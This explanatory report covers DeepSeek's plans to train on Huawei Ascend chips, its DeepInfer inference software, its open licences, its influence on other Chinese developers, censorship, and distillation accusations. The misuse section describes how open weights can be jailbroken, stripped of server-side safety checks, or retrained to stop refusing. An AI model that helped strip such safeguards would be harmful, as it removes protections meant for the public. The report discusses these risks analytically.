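Huawei may not be able to make enough chips for this. In the leaked minutes, Liang says Huawei's main constraint is production capacity, ahead of technology or software. Huawei had apparently allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. That is nearly eight times the number of H800s DeepSeek used to train V3, though the count doesn't show how well the chips work together. According to ChinaTalk, the investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about any other topic.

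On 3 November 2026 Cailianshe reported, citing several people in the chip supply chain, that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives the chip and the likely year. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays the same Chinese report. All of this rests on unnamed sources, and an earlier plan to train on Ascend failed. If a V5 trained on Ascend turns out well, it will be much better evidence of Chinese independence from Nvidia than V3 or R1 was.

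DeepSeek's latest release, on 1 December 2026, again concerns inference. It gives details of DeepInfer, the software that runs the company's V4.1 Flash model for paying customers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system already handled substantial traffic on Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the system then generated each answer at roughly 138 tokens a second. The system had already processed most of the input and cached the results, so the short wait does not show how fast the chips can process 98,000 new tokens.

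DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This fits The Information's story, but DeepSeek would have reason to support them in any case, because developers outside China can download the code.

### What DeepSeek publishes and what it withholds

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, papers on how it built them and a growing amount of the software for running them. It withholds its training data and the complete code for its training runs. In September 2025 it described the data in general terms, saying the pre-training material came mainly from publicly available sources. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers share both their training data and complete training code, and DeepSeek is unusually open for a leading developer.

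DeepSeek released V3 under two licences. The code had the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. A separate licence for the weights restricted their use, including a ban on military purposes. DeepSeek dropped these restrictions for R1 and released its weights under the MIT licence, as it has done with its models since, according to ChinaTalk. DeepInfer has the Apache 2.0 licence, which is similarly permissive and also deals explicitly with patents.

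### Why Liang gives the models away

Liang explained his reasons in the July 2024 interview with Lily Yu. He argued that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology changes fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised not to abandon it.

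The promise was easier to make when High-Flyer was paying for everything than it is now that DeepSeek has outside investors and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, Fan and Li report that Liang repeated it to investors in at least one meeting. DeepInfer also goes further than publishing weights, because it gives competitors software from DeepSeek's commercial service.

DeepSeek can still earn money because most customers don't want to run a very large model themselves. A business that installs an open model on its own machines owes DeepSeek nothing, so ChinaTalk infers that the company's main income comes from businesses that pay per token to use its servers. Liang apparently told investors that this revenue could reach hundreds of millions of US dollars in 2026.

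### The effect on other Chinese developers

The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025), a reprinted SCMP article with no named reporter, describes how competitors responded in the weeks after R1. The start-up StepFun released open models for video and voice, and Zhipu released one that generates images. Moonshot AI published some of its technical methods. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, said he would choose open source from the first day if he could start again. Baichuan narrowed its focus to medicine, and 01.AI stopped training very large models.

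The change lasted. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, among the companies that turned to open models within months of R1. Hugging Face runs the site where most developers publish such models, so it benefits from the trend but is also well placed to observe it.

DeepSeek did not start the movement by itself. Meta and Alibaba had published model weights before V3, and MiniMax released an open model in January 2025, too soon after V3 to have trained it in response. The analyst Grace Shao told the SCMP that Chinese founders born in the 1980s and 1990s wanted to prove that their companies could innovate and not just copy. R1 showed them that an open model could make a Chinese company famous abroad, which probably made the decision much easier for those already considering an open release.

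DeepSeek had influenced prices earlier. In May 2024 it offered V2, the predecessor of V3, at about one yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. (The reprinted article dates V2 to July 2024, when Liang's interview about it appeared.) After V2's release, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at V2's price. The model's efficient design made the low price possible, so open release alone did not cause the price war.

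### Misuse

In its September 2025 article in Nature, DeepSeek said that open models are particularly easy to "jailbreak", or manipulate into giving answers their developers meant to prevent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use separate software to check requests and answers and block harmful ones. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out those checks or retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

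In response, DeepSeek advised people who run its models to add their own safety controls. This helps with responsible users but not malicious ones. A stronger reply is that open weights let outside researchers find and fix faults, and that people also jailbreak closed models. The argument for openness gets weaker as models become more capable of helping with serious crimes.

Chow covered the warning for the SCMP. The feature Wency Chen co-wrote appeared almost eight months before the Nature article, and her Moore Threads piece was about a share sale. Chow also reported in November 2025 that Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, had reaffirmed the company's aim of building AGI despite AGI's potentially "dangerous" effects on society. According to ChinaTalk, such dangers never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors.

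### Censorship

Haiqing Yu's *Open source and under control* (2025) describes DeepSeek's position as a paradox, because the company champions open AI while working in one of the world's most controlled information environments. Its chatbot avoids questions on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Some of this control comes from filters on the company's own service and some from the model's training, so downloading the weights does not remove all of it.

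Open weights allow others to change the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Such retraining can address obvious refusals, but a subtle political slant would be harder to find and correct, especially without the training data. People who use DeepSeek's app still get the company's own version.

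### US complaints about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. It is a common technique, and DeepSeek used it openly when it tuned V3 on the output of its own R1-series model. American critics complain that DeepSeek also used its competitors' models without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital had invested in OpenAI, attacked technologists for supporting a Chinese model "trained off of leading U.S. frontier models". OpenAI said the same week that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which would have broken its terms of use.

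DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained V3-Base on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other companies' AI. The denial about reasoning is plausible because R1-Zero improved by having its own answers scored. Outsiders can't check V3-Base's training data because DeepSeek has not released it.

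The accusations have since become more specific. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of them, or around 1%, to DeepSeek. Carefully chosen exchanges can be valuable for post-training, so even that number could still matter. But it is far too small to explain how DeepSeek pre-trained its models, and it has no bearing on the savings from V3's design.
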